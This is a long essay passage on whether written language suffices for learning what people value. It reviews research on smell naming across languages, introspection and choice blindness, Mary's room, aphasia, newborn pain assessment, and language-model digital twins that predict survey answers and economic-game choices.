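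No robot moved in that study, but Xie and Alanwar tested two robot policies, programs that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. When only the instruction indicated which task to do, one policy completed the right task on 97% of trials. In scenes where the layout of the objects had always indicated the task during training, that policy never carried out an instruction to do a different task. The second policy carried out the new instruction 28% of the time and completed neither the new task nor the trained one 42% of the time.

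The first policy learned to ignore the words because, in training, they added no information beyond the layout. The reverse could also happen if a study found that faces and choices add nothing to what people say. A system that relied on that finding could fail the first time faces or choices do add something.

The models in these moral and robotic tests all learned from images as well as text, as many current models do, so the tests can't show what text alone would teach about values. Comparing these models with older ones trained only on text doesn't solve the problem, because the newer models are usually larger and trained on better text. Even a model trained without images may have learned from human raters, whose approval can reflect what they have seen and felt. Xu and colleagues add that companies disclose too little about training to separate these influences. A clean comparison would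 need two models with the same text and the same later training, with only one also trained on images.

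## Smells, tastes and choices that are hard to put into words

A model trained on text can learn only what people have put into words, and English speakers are bad at naming smells. When they smell familiar things such as coffee or peanut butter without seeing them, they name only about half correctly. Majid and Burenhult (2014), in *Odors are expressible in language*, remark that doctors would diagnose aphasia, a loss of language, in anyone who named visible objects this poorly.

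English speakers' trouble naming smells could come from the human brain or from the English language. Majid and Burenhult tested ten men who speak Jahai, a language of hunter-gatherers on the Malay Peninsula. Jahai has about a dozen verbs for kinds of smell. One of them covers flowers, ripe fruit, perfume, soap and the bearcat, an animal that smells of popcorn. The Jahai men and ten American men of similar age named the smells on 12 scratch cards, including cinnamon, petrol and onion, and also named 80 colours.

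The Jahai speakers agreed with one another about smells as much as they did about colours. The Americans agreed far less about smells than about colours, even though they knew all the scents from daily life and the Jahai didn't. The Americans' descriptions of smells averaged 66 letters, compared with five for the Jahai. One American, given cinnamon, tried "sweet" and "gum" before settling on Big Red, a brand of chewing gum. But the Jahai agreed less about colours than the Americans did, which partly explains why they did equally well with smells and colours.

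### How researchers score agreement

Majid and Burenhult used Simpson's diversity index, which ecologists use to measure how varied the species in a habitat are. Suppose speakers give N answers for one smell, and nᵢ of those answers are the i-th word. Then

D = Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / [N(N − 1)].

D is the chance that two answers picked at random are the same word. In Quartz's *How well you can identify colors, sounds, and tastes*, Majid imagines nine people naming a shade of green. Seven say "green", one says "teal" and one says "moss-colored". Only pairs of "green" answers match, so D is (7 × 6)/(9 × 8), or about 0.58. D would be 1 if all nine people used the same word and 0 if each used a different one.

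A high score shows that speakers agree, but not that their words tell a listener much. If everyone called every smell "nice", D would be 1 and nobody could tell lemon from smoke by the description. Let W be the word and O the odour. The information that the word carries about the odour is

I(W; O) = H(W) − H(W | O).

Agreement makes the last term small, because the odour nearly determines which word people use. But H(W) also has to be large, so speakers must use different words for different odours. The Specialty Coffee Association's article *The Vocabulary of Flavor* suggests that Jahai speakers would probably use a single word for the smell of every wine or coffee. They make finer distinctions where these matter to them. For example, one verb describes a bloody smell that attracts tigers, and applies to squirrel blood and crushed head lice.

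### Twenty languages and some wine experts

Majid, Roberts and colleagues (2018), in *Differential coding of perception in the world's languages*, applied the same index to how 313 speakers of 20 languages, three of them sign languages, named colours, shapes, sounds, textures, tastes and smells. Ranking these six categories by agreement gave 13 different orders, although Western thinkers since Aristotle have usually ranked sight first among the senses. Malay speakers agreed most about shapes and least about smells, while speakers of Umpila, an Australian language, did the reverse. Farsi and Lao speakers agreed completely on what to call each taste, but users of British Sign Language struggled to name them.

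Speakers of nearly all the languages agreed little on how to describe smells. Agreement averaged 0.31 among hunter-gatherers and 0.10 among everyone else, but the only hunter-gatherers in the sample were the Umpila speakers. Some differences seem to follow from what people do. Speakers agreed more about sounds where there were specialist musicians, and more about shapes where people made patterned pottery. With only 20 communities, though, it is hard to separate the effects of different customs.

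These results support the expressibility version of the sufficiency claim and count against the existing-text version. Jahai speakers name smells easily, so English speakers' difficulty doesn't prove that smells are beyond words. But people know things about smells that they haven't put into words. *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting*, a review of research on child development, reports that children can identify 79% of hazardous smells but name only 15% of them. A model is also unlikely to learn much from Jahai writing. *The Uneducated Nose* reports around a thousand speakers, and only one of the ten men in the experiment was fully literate.

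English speakers could extend their vocabulary instead. In *Do large language models understand us?*, Agüera y Arcas suspects that many people could learn to identify wines as master sommeliers do, perhaps if they started young. In *Not All Flavor Expertise Is Equal*, Croijmans and Majid (2016) found that training as an adult has modest effects. They asked 22 wine experts, 20 coffee experts and 21 novices, nearly all native Dutch speakers, to describe five red wines and five coffees. Wine experts scored 0.09 for agreement on their first words for a wine's smell, compared with 0.03 for novices, but this advantage disappeared when all their words were counted. Coffee experts agreed no more than novices did on their first words for coffee, and neither group of experts was better than novices at naming everyday smells such as garlic and leather.

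The coffee experts may still have conveyed more than their scores suggest. Novices tended to call every coffee bitter or sour, while the experts used different words for different coffees, such as "chocolate" and "balanced" for one from Brazil. Croijmans and Majid based this on a rough comparison of the most frequent words, but it illustrates how people can convey more information even when they agree less on which words to use.

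### Liking a smell without being able to name it

People can say whether they like a smell even if they can't say what it is. In the study of 20 languages, people used more words of approval and disgust for smells than for anything else. A woman can tell her brother that she loves one scented candle and can't stand another, but he would have to smell the candles himself to choose a third for her.

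He can't safely rely on other people's tastes either. *Human pairs show collective benefit in olfactory perception* (Yavuz, Sayahpour and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the molecules in a smell account for about 41% of the variation in how pleasant people find it, differences between individuals for 54%, and culture for 6%. So even a complete record of what people have written about smells would leave a lot to ask each person.

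Conversation can help people who have no special vocabulary. Yavuz and colleagues had 20 pairs of people judge smells separately, then discuss each one and agree on an answer. When only one partner had been right at first, the pair chose the right answer 72% of the time when telling smells apart and 64% of the time when identifying them. Pairs beat the average of their two members, though overall they did no better than their more accurate member. People's confident answers were more often correct, so the partners may have succeeded partly by telling each other how sure they were, which uses language but doesn't require anyone to describe a smell.

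### Four identical pairs of stockings

People also have trouble saying why they chose something. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, yet people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewers asked about it directly.

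In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words. Those who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Eight such cues doubled the average frequency of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the word pairs but hardly ever gave them as a reason for their answers. Instead, they said that their mothers used Tide, or that they liked the box.

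Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They also noted that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that students who mentioned their mothers may have been naming a more important cause than the word pairs. According to the encyclopaedia article *Introspection illusion*, Wilson admitted in 2002 that the 1977 claims had gone too far. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply to the stocking study, argues that the experiment tested whether people know what caused their decision, whereas introspection should concern the process of deciding.

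Another problem with using the stockings against the sufficiency claim is that the shoppers had no reason to care which side of the table their pair came from. A camera that recorded the table's layout would have predicted their choices better than their explanations did, so language would do worse than the camera by a behavioural criterion. But a shop that used this information to always hand customers the pair on the right would not serve them any better.

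### When people report their reasons well

More recent evidence suggests that people can describe their choices accurately when the options have clear features. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had American adults make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films to watch. Each option had nine features, such as the size of the home or the quality of the film's plot. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers compared those reports with the weights that best explained the choices.

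For the average participant, the weights they reported correlated with the weights estimated from their choices at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and at 0.57 for films. Decision scientists who had read a description of the home studies expected a correlation of only 0.44. Participants weren't simply inferring their reasons from their own choices, because observers who saw the same choices, and were paid more for accurate answers, estimated the weights less well.

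Morris and colleagues also calculated that people's reports contained 72% to 81% of the information in the weights estimated from their choices. So the choices contained some information that the reports didn't, although some of the difference may be error in the estimates. About half the participants in the studies of homes used only one feature, which is easy to report, but the correlations stayed high without those participants.

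The design made it easier for participants to put their reasons into words. The researchers told them at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and had already named every feature that could matter. The woman in the strip-lit restaurant had no list that included lighting, and she told her friends that the food was poor. Like the students who mentioned the Tide box, she gave a reason that anyone would accept.

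### Explaining a preference can change it

Asking people for reasons can also change their preferences. In *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 students judged strawberry jams. Those who analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with expert tasters than those who did not. In a second study, 243 students considered which courses to take, and analysing their reasons made their choices match other students' evaluations of the courses less closely.

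But a student who disagrees with experts about jam hasn't made a mistake if she enjoys what she eats. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, raised this objection themselves and looked for a better criterion. They showed 43 women at the University of Virginia two posters of paintings, by Monet and Van Gogh, and three humorous posters, such as a photograph of a cat on a rope captioned "Gimme a Break". Roughly half the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, knowing that they wouldn't have to hand in their answers. The others wrote about their studies and career plans. All the women then rated the posters and privately chose one to take home.

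Only one of the 21 women who had written about their studies took a humorous poster, compared with eight of the 22 who had explained their tastes. About 25 days later, a researcher reached 40 of the women by phone and asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and what they would sell it for. The women who had explained their tastes were less satisfied, scoring −0.26 on a scale with an average of about zero, while the others scored 0.26.

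Wilson and colleagues think that people explain their tastes with whatever is easiest to say. Someone who loves a Monet may find it easier to say that a haystack is a dull subject, come to believe it, and choose a picture of a cat instead. After a few weeks, her usual way of looking at pictures returns and she no longer prefers the cat. In an earlier study, explaining political attitudes changed the views of people who knew little about politics, but not of people who knew a lot.

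This account explains why women switched to the humorous posters, but not why, among the women who took a painting, those who had explained their tastes were also less satisfied (−0.10 compared with 0.23). These groups were small, so the difference could be chance. The jam, course and poster studies had similar results, but Wilson and Schooler worked on all three, and two had fewer than 50 participants. These studies are not enough to show that explaining a preference usually does harm.

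The poster study is also weaker evidence against language than it seems. The women who wrote about their studies rated the posters on a scale from "dislike very much" to "like very much", which counts as linguistic data, and their ratings were a reasonable guide to what they would enjoy. Women in both groups gave high ratings to the poster they then chose, but the ratings were less reliable among those who had first explained their tastes. To learn what a person likes, it may therefore be better to ask how much she likes each thing before asking why. This is a problem for Edelman's proposal that institutions should ask people for the reasons behind their choices.

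### Defending a choice nobody made

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed participants pairs of photographs of faces and asked them to point to the one they found more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants usually failed to notice the swap and gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected. The researchers called this choice blindness.

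Here, behaviour clearly adds information to words. A listener who heard only the explanation would believe that the man preferred the second face, and she could correct that mistake with a record of where he had pointed. Whether the correction matters depends on how much he preferred the first face. If he found the two about equally attractive, either photograph would suit him, so the gain G from the extra data would be close to zero and the tolerance version of the claim would still hold.

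These experiments are not all evidence of the same failure. The shoppers didn't mention something that influenced their choice, but it wasn't something they cared about. Explaining their taste in posters seems to have temporarily distorted people's preferences. If a participant had no firm preference between two faces, his explanation could have helped create one.

The last possibility would violate an assumption behind the formula I(V; X | L) = 0, that what a person cares about stays fixed while someone collects her words. Suppose she cares about V₀ before an interview and V₁ after it. Her answers may describe V₁ well and V₀ badly, so the formula could hold for V₁ but not for V₀. Irving would accept some changes of this kind, because he wants answers that people endorse after reflection. One way to tell a useful change from a passing one is to check whether people are still content weeks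 later, as the poster study did.

### What Mary couldn't learn from books

Philosophers have a more general argument that some knowledge can't be put into words. In *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, Frank Jackson (1982) imagined a scientist called Mary who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She has used black-and-white books and television to learn every physical fact about colour, including everything that happens in people's eyes and brains when they see it. When she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn something new, namely what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded that the physical facts can't be all the facts.

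The philosopher David Lewis replied that Mary gains abilities, not a new fact. She can now recognise red by looking, remember it and imagine it, much as someone who learns to ride a bicycle gains a skill that no manual could give her. Other philosophers think she learns a new way to grasp a fact she already knew. Jackson later gave up his conclusion.

Whichever reply is right, Mary's case doesn't help a critic who wants to add brain scans to interviews, because she already knows everything a scan could show. If her books leave something out, so does every record of other people's behaviour and brain activity, and she has to see red herself to get it. In terms of the formula, Mary has both L and X, so we can't learn from her ignorance what X adds to L.

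Mary could also serve other people well. The blind woman whose husband was choosing between reds couldn't predict what he would think of a third because she lacked information about it. Mary knows how his brain responds to each shade, so she could tell him which paint he would like for the hall, even though she has never seen any of them.

### Deciding whether to have a child

Mary's problem becomes more practical when someone has to decide whether to have an experience that is new to her. In *Transformative Experience*, L. A. Paul (2014) considers a woman deciding whether to have her first child. According to the standard theory of rational choice, she should choose the action with the highest expected value to her. Paul argues that she can't work out the expected value of having a child, because much of it depends on what it will be like for her, and she can't know this until she has one.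 Her friends can tell her that they are exhausted and have never been happier, but not how it will feel to her. Having a child may also change what she cares about, so it isn't clear whether she should go by her present preferences or by the ones she would have as a mother.

The main reply is that she doesn't need to know what it will be like, only how good it is likely to be. Someone who has never eaten durian can decide whether to try it by asking people who usually share her tastes. Similarly, the woman could ask parents and childless people who resemble her how satisfied they are, and estimate from their answers how satisfied she would be. She would be choosing from words alone, so if this reply works, it supports the tolerance version of the sufficiency claim.

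How well parents' reports can guide a woman deciding whether to have a child depends on how well they predict her own satisfaction. Individual differences account for more than half the variation in how pleasant people find smells, and a wrong prediction matters much more when the choice is about having a child. Parents may also be reluctant to admit regret. Records of their behavior, such as how they sleep or whether they have a second child, might help correct for this. But even honest parents would be judging by preferences that their children had helped to form, and the woman would still have to decide how much weight to give those preferences now.

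A woman deciding whether to have a child could look after a friend's baby for a week. Her reactions might surprise her, and a record of them would be non-linguistic data that her friend's account of parenthood couldn't supply. But it would still be a poor guide to twenty years with a child of her own.

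## People who cannot speak: aphasia and early infancy

Everyone in the studies so far could answer questions about what they liked, even if their answers were sometimes wrong. Some people can't, such as adults who have lost most of their language to a stroke and newborn babies, who have never had any. If people hold their values in words, losing the words should damage the values. And if text is enough to learn what people care about, it should also be enough to learn what babies care about.

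### Thinking without language

People with global aphasia, the most severe form, can hardly speak or write, and they understand little of what others say. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* (Ivanova and colleagues, 2021) tested two people with this condition, S.A. and P.R., who had extensive damage to the left side of the brain. Neither could name any pictures aloud. When they tried to write the names, S.A. got 24 out of 60 right and P.R. got two. Yet both did as well as healthy people on a wordless task about pictured events.

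*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews many similar cases. People with severe aphasia have solved arithmetic and algebra problems, worked out causes and effects, and understood that someone else held a false belief. Brain scans of healthy people are consistent with these cases. Certain areas respond whenever a person reads, hears or produces sentences, but respond little while the same person does sums, reasons logically or thinks about what somebody else believes.

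*Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* objects that the best-known of these patients had lost mainly grammar, not all language, and could still match single words to pictures. Patients who couldn't match words to pictures reasoned badly. The objection applies to S.A. and P.R., who scored well at matching words to pictures and recognising synonyms, and so may still have been able to talk to themselves silently. But poor reasoning in the most severe cases doesn't prove that reasoning needs words. Fedorenko and colleagues point out that the brain's language areas lie close to areas that support reasoning, so a large stroke can damage both.

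The abilities in the review don't include caring about anything, which is a bigger gap for the question of values. A man might still be able to do algebra but no longer care about his children.

Gleichgerrcht, Torralva and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Making Cognition in Primary Progressive Aphasia*, came closer by studying choices. They gave a gambling game to ten people with a dementia that gradually damages language and to 14 healthy people. Players had to learn by trial and error which packs of cards paid best in the long run. The healthy players learned this and the patients didn't, but the patients' results were unrelated to their scores on language tests. This suggests that the disease harmed their choices in some way other than by damaging language. But ten patients are too few to rule out a moderate link, and the patients may have wanted to win without being able to work out how.

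### Asking with pictures

*Canadian Occupational Performance Measure Supported by Talking Mats* describes a way for therapists to find out what someone with aphasia wants without depending on speech. The interviewer chooses a topic, such as relationships, and offers pictures of options, such as visiting friends. The client places each picture on a visual scale that runs between feelings such as happy and unsure. The interviewer asks open questions to avoid steering the answers, and the client can review the mat and move the pictures.

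One stroke team used the mats with M, a man who had severe difficulty speaking and understanding. In *Implementing a framework for goal setting in community based stroke rehabilitation*, a member of the team recalls that "just sitting talking to him we would've got nowhere".

It is harder to know whether the mats record people's preferences accurately. *The ICF as a common language for rehabilitation goal-setting* compared the priorities patients expressed on the mats with those of the professionals treating them, and took the overlap as a sign that the method is reliable. But staff may simply know what most patients want, and the mats are most useful when a patient wants something staff didn't expect. *Appraising the quality of tools used to record patient-reported outcomes* notes that nobody has formally tested how well the mats measure opinions in any specific group of patients. Researchers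 could check whether people place the pictures the same way a week later, and whether they take up the activities they ranked highly.

Maxwell, O'Brien and colleagues (2021), in *Using a multidisciplinary approach to reveal decision-making capacity within acute care*, describe a 67-year-old woman with Wernicke's aphasia, which leaves people speaking fluently but making little sense. When the question of long-term care arose, a speech therapist used supported communication, which supplements speech with aids such as gestures, pictures and written key words. The woman expressed a wish to go home. The hospital team then assessed whether she could make that decision, partly by looking at how she functioned in practice. A purely verbal test might have wrongly found her incapable of deciding. According to *Informed Consent in Patients with Aphasia*, clinicians often mistake a loss of language for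 a loss of judgement.

These cases show that people can still have and express preferences after losing much of their language. Nobody had measured their preferences before the illness, so the cases don't show whether those preferences changed.

The mats may also count as language, since placing a picture under a happy face is much like ticking "very satisfied" on a form, which does. But M understood few words, so the pictures had to convey much of the question as well as his answer. His case therefore supports Irving's advice to ask people what they want, but it also shows that we can ask without relying on sentences.

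### Values that people formed while they had language

The woman's wish to go home is only weak evidence against Millidge's theory that human values are made of words, because even a cat may want to go home. Patriotism or a sense of justice would make a better test. For instance, researchers could show people with global aphasia pictures of someone sharing food unfairly and see whether they try to correct it. Even if they clearly did, this would count only against the literal version of the theory.

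A defender of language can also reply that these adults formed their values while they could still speak, and may have needed language to form them even if they don't need it to keep them. Fedorenko and colleagues discuss similar proposals about thinking in general, in which language helps some abilities develop but a mature brain no longer needs it. In *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, a response to their review, Watumull goes further and argues that language creates thoughts, mainly so that people can communicate with themselves.

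People who grew up without language would be a better test. Some deaf children of hearing parents spend years with almost none, because they can't hear speech and nobody around them signs. Fedorenko and colleagues report that such people can still learn mathematics, work out chains of causes and acquire a rich knowledge of the world. The lack of language does harm many aspects of their development and delay some kinds of reasoning. So complex thought can develop without language, but this evidence doesn't cover what these people care about.

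If a woman with aphasia formed her values while she could write, her old letters may still describe them. Her brother could learn from them that she hates people fussing over her. The law in some countries also makes use of people's earlier words. *Person-centered care for people with aphasia* explains that people can make decisions about their care in advance, in case they later become unable to decide.

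Illness can change what people want. A woman might write in a letter at fifty that she would rather die than lose her speech, and at seventy, with aphasia, enjoy every morning in her garden. Her letter would no longer describe her values well. To learn what she values now, her brother would have to ask her with pictures or gestures, or watch how she spends her mornings.

### Operating on newborns

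A newborn has no earlier writing to show what it cares about. For decades, many doctors believed that newborns couldn't feel pain, or at least not as adults do, and often operated on them with little or no anaesthesia. *Pediatric Perioperative Stress Responses and Anesthesia* (Yuki, Matsunami and colleagues, 2017) cites a report from the 1980s on surgery to close the ductus arteriosus, a blood vessel near the heart that normally closes by itself after birth. In that report, 77% of newborns received only a muscle relaxant, or a muscle relaxant and nitrous oxide. A muscle relaxant stops a baby from moving but doesn't relieve pain, and nitrous oxide is only a weak anaesthetic.

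*Pain and Its Effects in the Human Neonate and Fetus* (Anand and Hickey, 1988) lists the reasons doctors gave for discounting newborns' pain. Early studies had concluded that newborns reacted to pinpricks without involving the cortex. Doctors also argued that babies might not remember pain, that a high pain threshold would protect them during birth, and that their nerves were not fully coated in myelin, the fatty layer that speeds up signals. Anand and Hickey reply that adults' pain signals also travel along nerves with little or no myelin, and that signals in a baby have a shorter distance to travel. A more recent review, *Fetal Pain*, says that many clinicians were worried about the risks of opiates, rather than relying on evidence that newborns felt nothing.

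Anand, Sippell and Aynsley-Green (1987), in *Randomised trial of fentanyl anaesthesia in preterm babies undergoing surgery*, studied 16 premature babies having surgery on the ductus arteriosus. Every baby received nitrous oxide and a muscle relaxant, and eight, chosen at random, also received fentanyl, a strong opioid. The relaxant would have kept the babies from crying or pulling away, so the researchers looked for signs of stress in their blood and urine.

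The babies who did not receive fentanyl released significantly more adrenaline, noradrenaline and other stress hormones, and their blood sugar rose further. Two and three days later, their urine contained more of a substance that indicates muscle breakdown. They also had circulatory and metabolic complications after surgery and, according to Yuki and colleagues, needed more ventilator support.

A trial of sixteen babies is small, but larger trials had similar results. Yuki and colleagues describe a trial of 36 newborns having other kinds of surgery. Those who didn't receive the anaesthetic halothane had more complications, including stomach bleeding and irregular heartbeats. In a third trial, of newborns having heart surgery, deeper anaesthesia led to fewer severe infections and fewer deaths.

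Anand had not expected babies to react so strongly. According to a summary of Washington University School of Medicine's *Kanwaljeet S. Anand Oral History*, colleagues at first received the research without enthusiasm, and then newspapers turned it into a scandal about doctors who operated on babies without anaesthesia. Andersen (2020), in *To know where we came from*, also credits Jill Lawson with helping to change medical practice. Lawson's premature son had heart surgery without anaesthesia and later died, and she told the story publicly. Words therefore mattered a great deal in persuading doctors, but they came from a mother describing what had happened to her child.

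Anand and Hickey concede that none of their evidence shows whether newborns experience pain as older children and adults do. A body can release stress hormones without anyone feeling anything, and fentanyl might have lowered the hormones directly. But the babies in the trial who did not get fentanyl fared worse, which was reason enough to change how doctors treated babies. The evidence that they fared worse came from their blood, urine and recovery after surgery, and none of them could have given it in words.

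### Faces, cries and brain waves

Babies' behaviour is more direct evidence of what they feel. Anand and Hickey describe a randomised study of circumcision, which doctors often performed without an anaesthetic. The behaviour of 90% of the circumcised babies changed for more than 22 hours, compared with 16% of the uncircumcised babies. A similar study found no such changes in babies who had received a local anaesthetic. A simple reflex would be unlikely to affect behaviour for most of a day. Trained listeners can also distinguish cries of pain from cries of hunger or fear.

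In *Personal perspectives*, the psychologist Ruth Grunau recalls developing the Neonatal Facial Coding System with Kenneth Craig in the 1980s. Observers score particular facial movements, such as a bulging brow or tightly shut eyes. Many later scales combine these movements with measures such as heart rate. In *Electroencephalography during acute painful procedures in neonates*, Gunawan, Baxter and colleagues (2026) count more than 40 pain scales for babies, but warn that many of the responses these scales record also occur when nothing painful is happening.

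Some researchers hope that brain activity will be a more specific sign of pain. Electroencephalography (EEG) records this activity through electrodes on the scalp. Gunawan and colleagues found 55 studies that used or planned to use EEG to study pain in newborns, nearly all involving a heel lance, the prick that nurses use to collect blood. Researchers can check that a measure responds to pain rather than to any touch by comparing a real heel lance with a harmless imitation. *Establishing a standardised approach for the measurement of neonatal noxious-evoked brain activity* describes this comparison in babies at two English hospitals, using a measure developed in Oxford. No pain scale for newborns yet includes brain activity, partly because its reliability and meaning are still uncertain.

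These measures still depend partly on language. *Prefrontal Cortical Near-Infrared Spectroscopy for Acute Pain Assessment in Infants* explains that doctors treat adults' own reports as the best measure of their pain, and that those reports match activity in the cortex. A baby's grimace or brain response suggests pain partly because adults who respond in a similar way say that it hurts. *New techniques, new challenges* describes an adult who was awake while doctors put a tube down the windpipe and who reported a feeling of suffocation. But adults' descriptions can't show that newborns feel the same. Doctors in the 1970s knew what adults said about pain, and many still thought that newborns were different.

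The official definition of pain used to give words a special place. In 1979, the International Association for the Study of Pain defined it as an unpleasant experience that people associate with damage to the body, or one "described in terms of such damage". A note added that each person learns to use the word through injuries in early life. Canepa, Raffini and Ramenghi (2024), in *Terminology matters*, object that this is hard or impossible to apply to newborns. Anand and Craig had complained in 1996 that the definition depended on self-report and so could exclude babies and people with language disorders. *Reconsidering the International Association for the Study of Pain definition of pain* also reports the defence that clinicians don't need words to detect pain because facial expressions would probably be enough. The association revised its definition in 2020 and, as *A systematic review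 of neurophysiological sensing for the assessment of acute pain* notes, added that verbal description is only one of several ways to express pain.

### General facts and one baby's pain

A defender of language can rightly point out that all these findings are now in print. Someone who has never seen a baby can learn from them that newborns need anaesthesia during surgery, and so can an AI model trained on text. Researchers had to take blood samples and watch babies' faces to discover this, but once they had written it down, others could learn it without repeating the observations.

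The observations were still necessary at the time. A reader in 1980 could have found textbooks that recommended anaesthesia for newborns and other authors who doubted that newborns felt pain, and she could not have determined which was right by rereading them.

Text has a more lasting limit when the question is about one baby. Suppose a boy is lying in an incubator two hours after an operation, and that one in five babies is in serious pain at that stage. If V is whether he is one of them, and a doctor knows only the general figure, her uncertainty is

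H(V) = −0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.8 log₂ 0.8 ≈ 0.72 bits.

She could reduce it by reading studies of babies of his weight who had the same operation. But once she has used everything on his chart, more reading will not help her distinguish him from other babies with the same chart, though seeing his face might. In the notation of the first section, I(V; X | L) is above zero if she can learn anything about his pain from his face (X) that she can't learn from the studies and the chart (L).

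Whether this matters depends on the decision. Every baby needs an anaesthetic during heart surgery, so the general fact settles that question, and the gain G from watching the boy's face beforehand is close to zero. Afterwards, the doctor has to decide whether to give him more morphine, which can slow a baby's breathing. If she treats ten babies like him, eight will run that risk for little benefit, and if she treats none, two will be in pain.

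A 2025 research plan, *Is noxious stimulus-evoked electroencephalography response a reliable, valid, and interpretable outcome measure*, describes pain relief for newborns in hospital as ad hoc and suboptimal. It attributes this mainly to the difficulty of assessing pain in patients who can't speak. The finding that newborns feel pain has been in print for almost four decades, but it doesn't tell doctors how much pain a particular baby is in.

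A nurse can watch the boy and write "grimacing since three, calmer when held". Her note is linguistic data, and a doctor at home can act on it. So text can describe the boy's present state, but only if somebody observes him and reports it. The nurse also has to keep looking, because a note that he is calm may be wrong ten minutes later, whereas a note that his grandfather loves the sea may stay accurate for years. She could replace her notes with a continuous log of his heart rate and facial movements, but calling that log language would make the claim true by definition.

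The problem is easy to overlook because most adults can report their own state. A doctor who wants to know whether a patient's knee hurts can just ask. The woman with Wernicke's aphasia was less able to report her state than that patient, but more able than the baby. Even if every study had found that people in her position wanted to go home, the team would still have had to find out whether she did.

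## Predicting choices from interviews, behaviour and brain scans

What people say may help others predict answers they haven't given yet. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested how much a language model could learn about someone from one long conversation. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. It asked for their life stories and their views on matters such as policing, and made up its own follow-up questions. The researchers then gave each transcript, about 6,500 words on average, to a language model and told it to answer new questions as that person would.

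The participants and the model took the same tests, including 177 questions from the General Social Survey, which asks Americans about their attitudes and circumstances, and a 44-item personality questionnaire. The participants also played five economic games for real money, including the dictator game, in which a player decides how much of a sum to give someone else.

### What the 85% means

People don't always answer a question the same way twice, so Park and colleagues had everyone repeat the tests two weeks later. On the survey, participants repeated 81.25% of their answers on average, while the model matched 68.85%. Dividing one by the other gives the normalised accuracy:

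68.85 / 81.25 ≈ 0.85.

The model therefore predicted people's answers 85% as well as people reproduced their own, which is different from getting 85% of the answers right. Random guesses would have matched 27% of the answers. A model that knew only a person's age, gender, race and politics had a normalised accuracy of 0.71, so the interview added 0.14.

| Test | Model with interview | Same person two weeks later | Normalised score |
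|---|---|---|---|
| Survey (share of answers matched) | 69% | 81% | 0.85 |
| Personality (correlation) | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Economic games (correlation) | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.66 |

A model's normalised score can exceed 1, so 1 is not the noise ceiling. Suppose a woman gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question nine times out of ten. Two of her answers will match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, but a model that always gives her usual answer will be right 90% of the time, for a normalised score of 0.90/0.82, or about 1.10. The model in the experiment therefore had more room to improve than its score of 0.85 suggests.

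In a later version of the paper, Park and colleagues repeated the study with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and examined how it used the interviews. The transcripts contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. When the researchers deleted 80% of each transcript, the model's accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. When they instead replaced the transcripts with bullet-point summaries, it fell to 68.7%, so its accuracy depended much more on what people had said than on how they said it.

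These are good results for language, but surveys and personality questionnaires are verbal criteria, which favour it.

### Games played for money

The economic games test predictions against people's choices rather than their descriptions of themselves, and here the interviews helped much less. In the later version, Park and colleagues put every choice on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how far each prediction was from it. The model was off by 0.28 on average with the interviews and by 0.27 with only demographic facts. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have been off by 0.28. Participants' own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21, so the choices were consistent enough for a better predictor to improve on the average.

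Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves and which values they express, but not how they apply those values when money or their reputation is at stake. The model also contributed to the error by predicting that people would choose the largest earnings more often than they did. Training another model on participants' own responses reduced its error to 0.24, but it did so by predicting the same answer for nearly everyone. A version trained with demographic facts alone had an error of 0.25.

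A defender of language can reply that the interviewer never asked people how they would share money with a stranger. Park and colleagues propose adding questions about imaginary divisions of money. They did not test whether non-linguistic data would have predicted people's choices in the games any better. The games therefore show that two hours of general conversation can miss something about how people treat others, but not whether a better conversation would have revealed it.

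### Digital twins

A digital twin is a language model that imitates one person using detailed information about them. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia et al., 2025) is a public dataset for making digital twins. It contains more than 2,000 Americans' answers to over 500 questions about their personalities, circumstances, reasoning and economic preferences. In early tests, twins predicted held-out answers 88% as accurately as people repeated their own answers, which looked as encouraging as the interview study's results.

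Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), including Toubia, then ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies and compared each person's answers with their twin's on 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. They measured accuracy by how close the two answers were. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.83.

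| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

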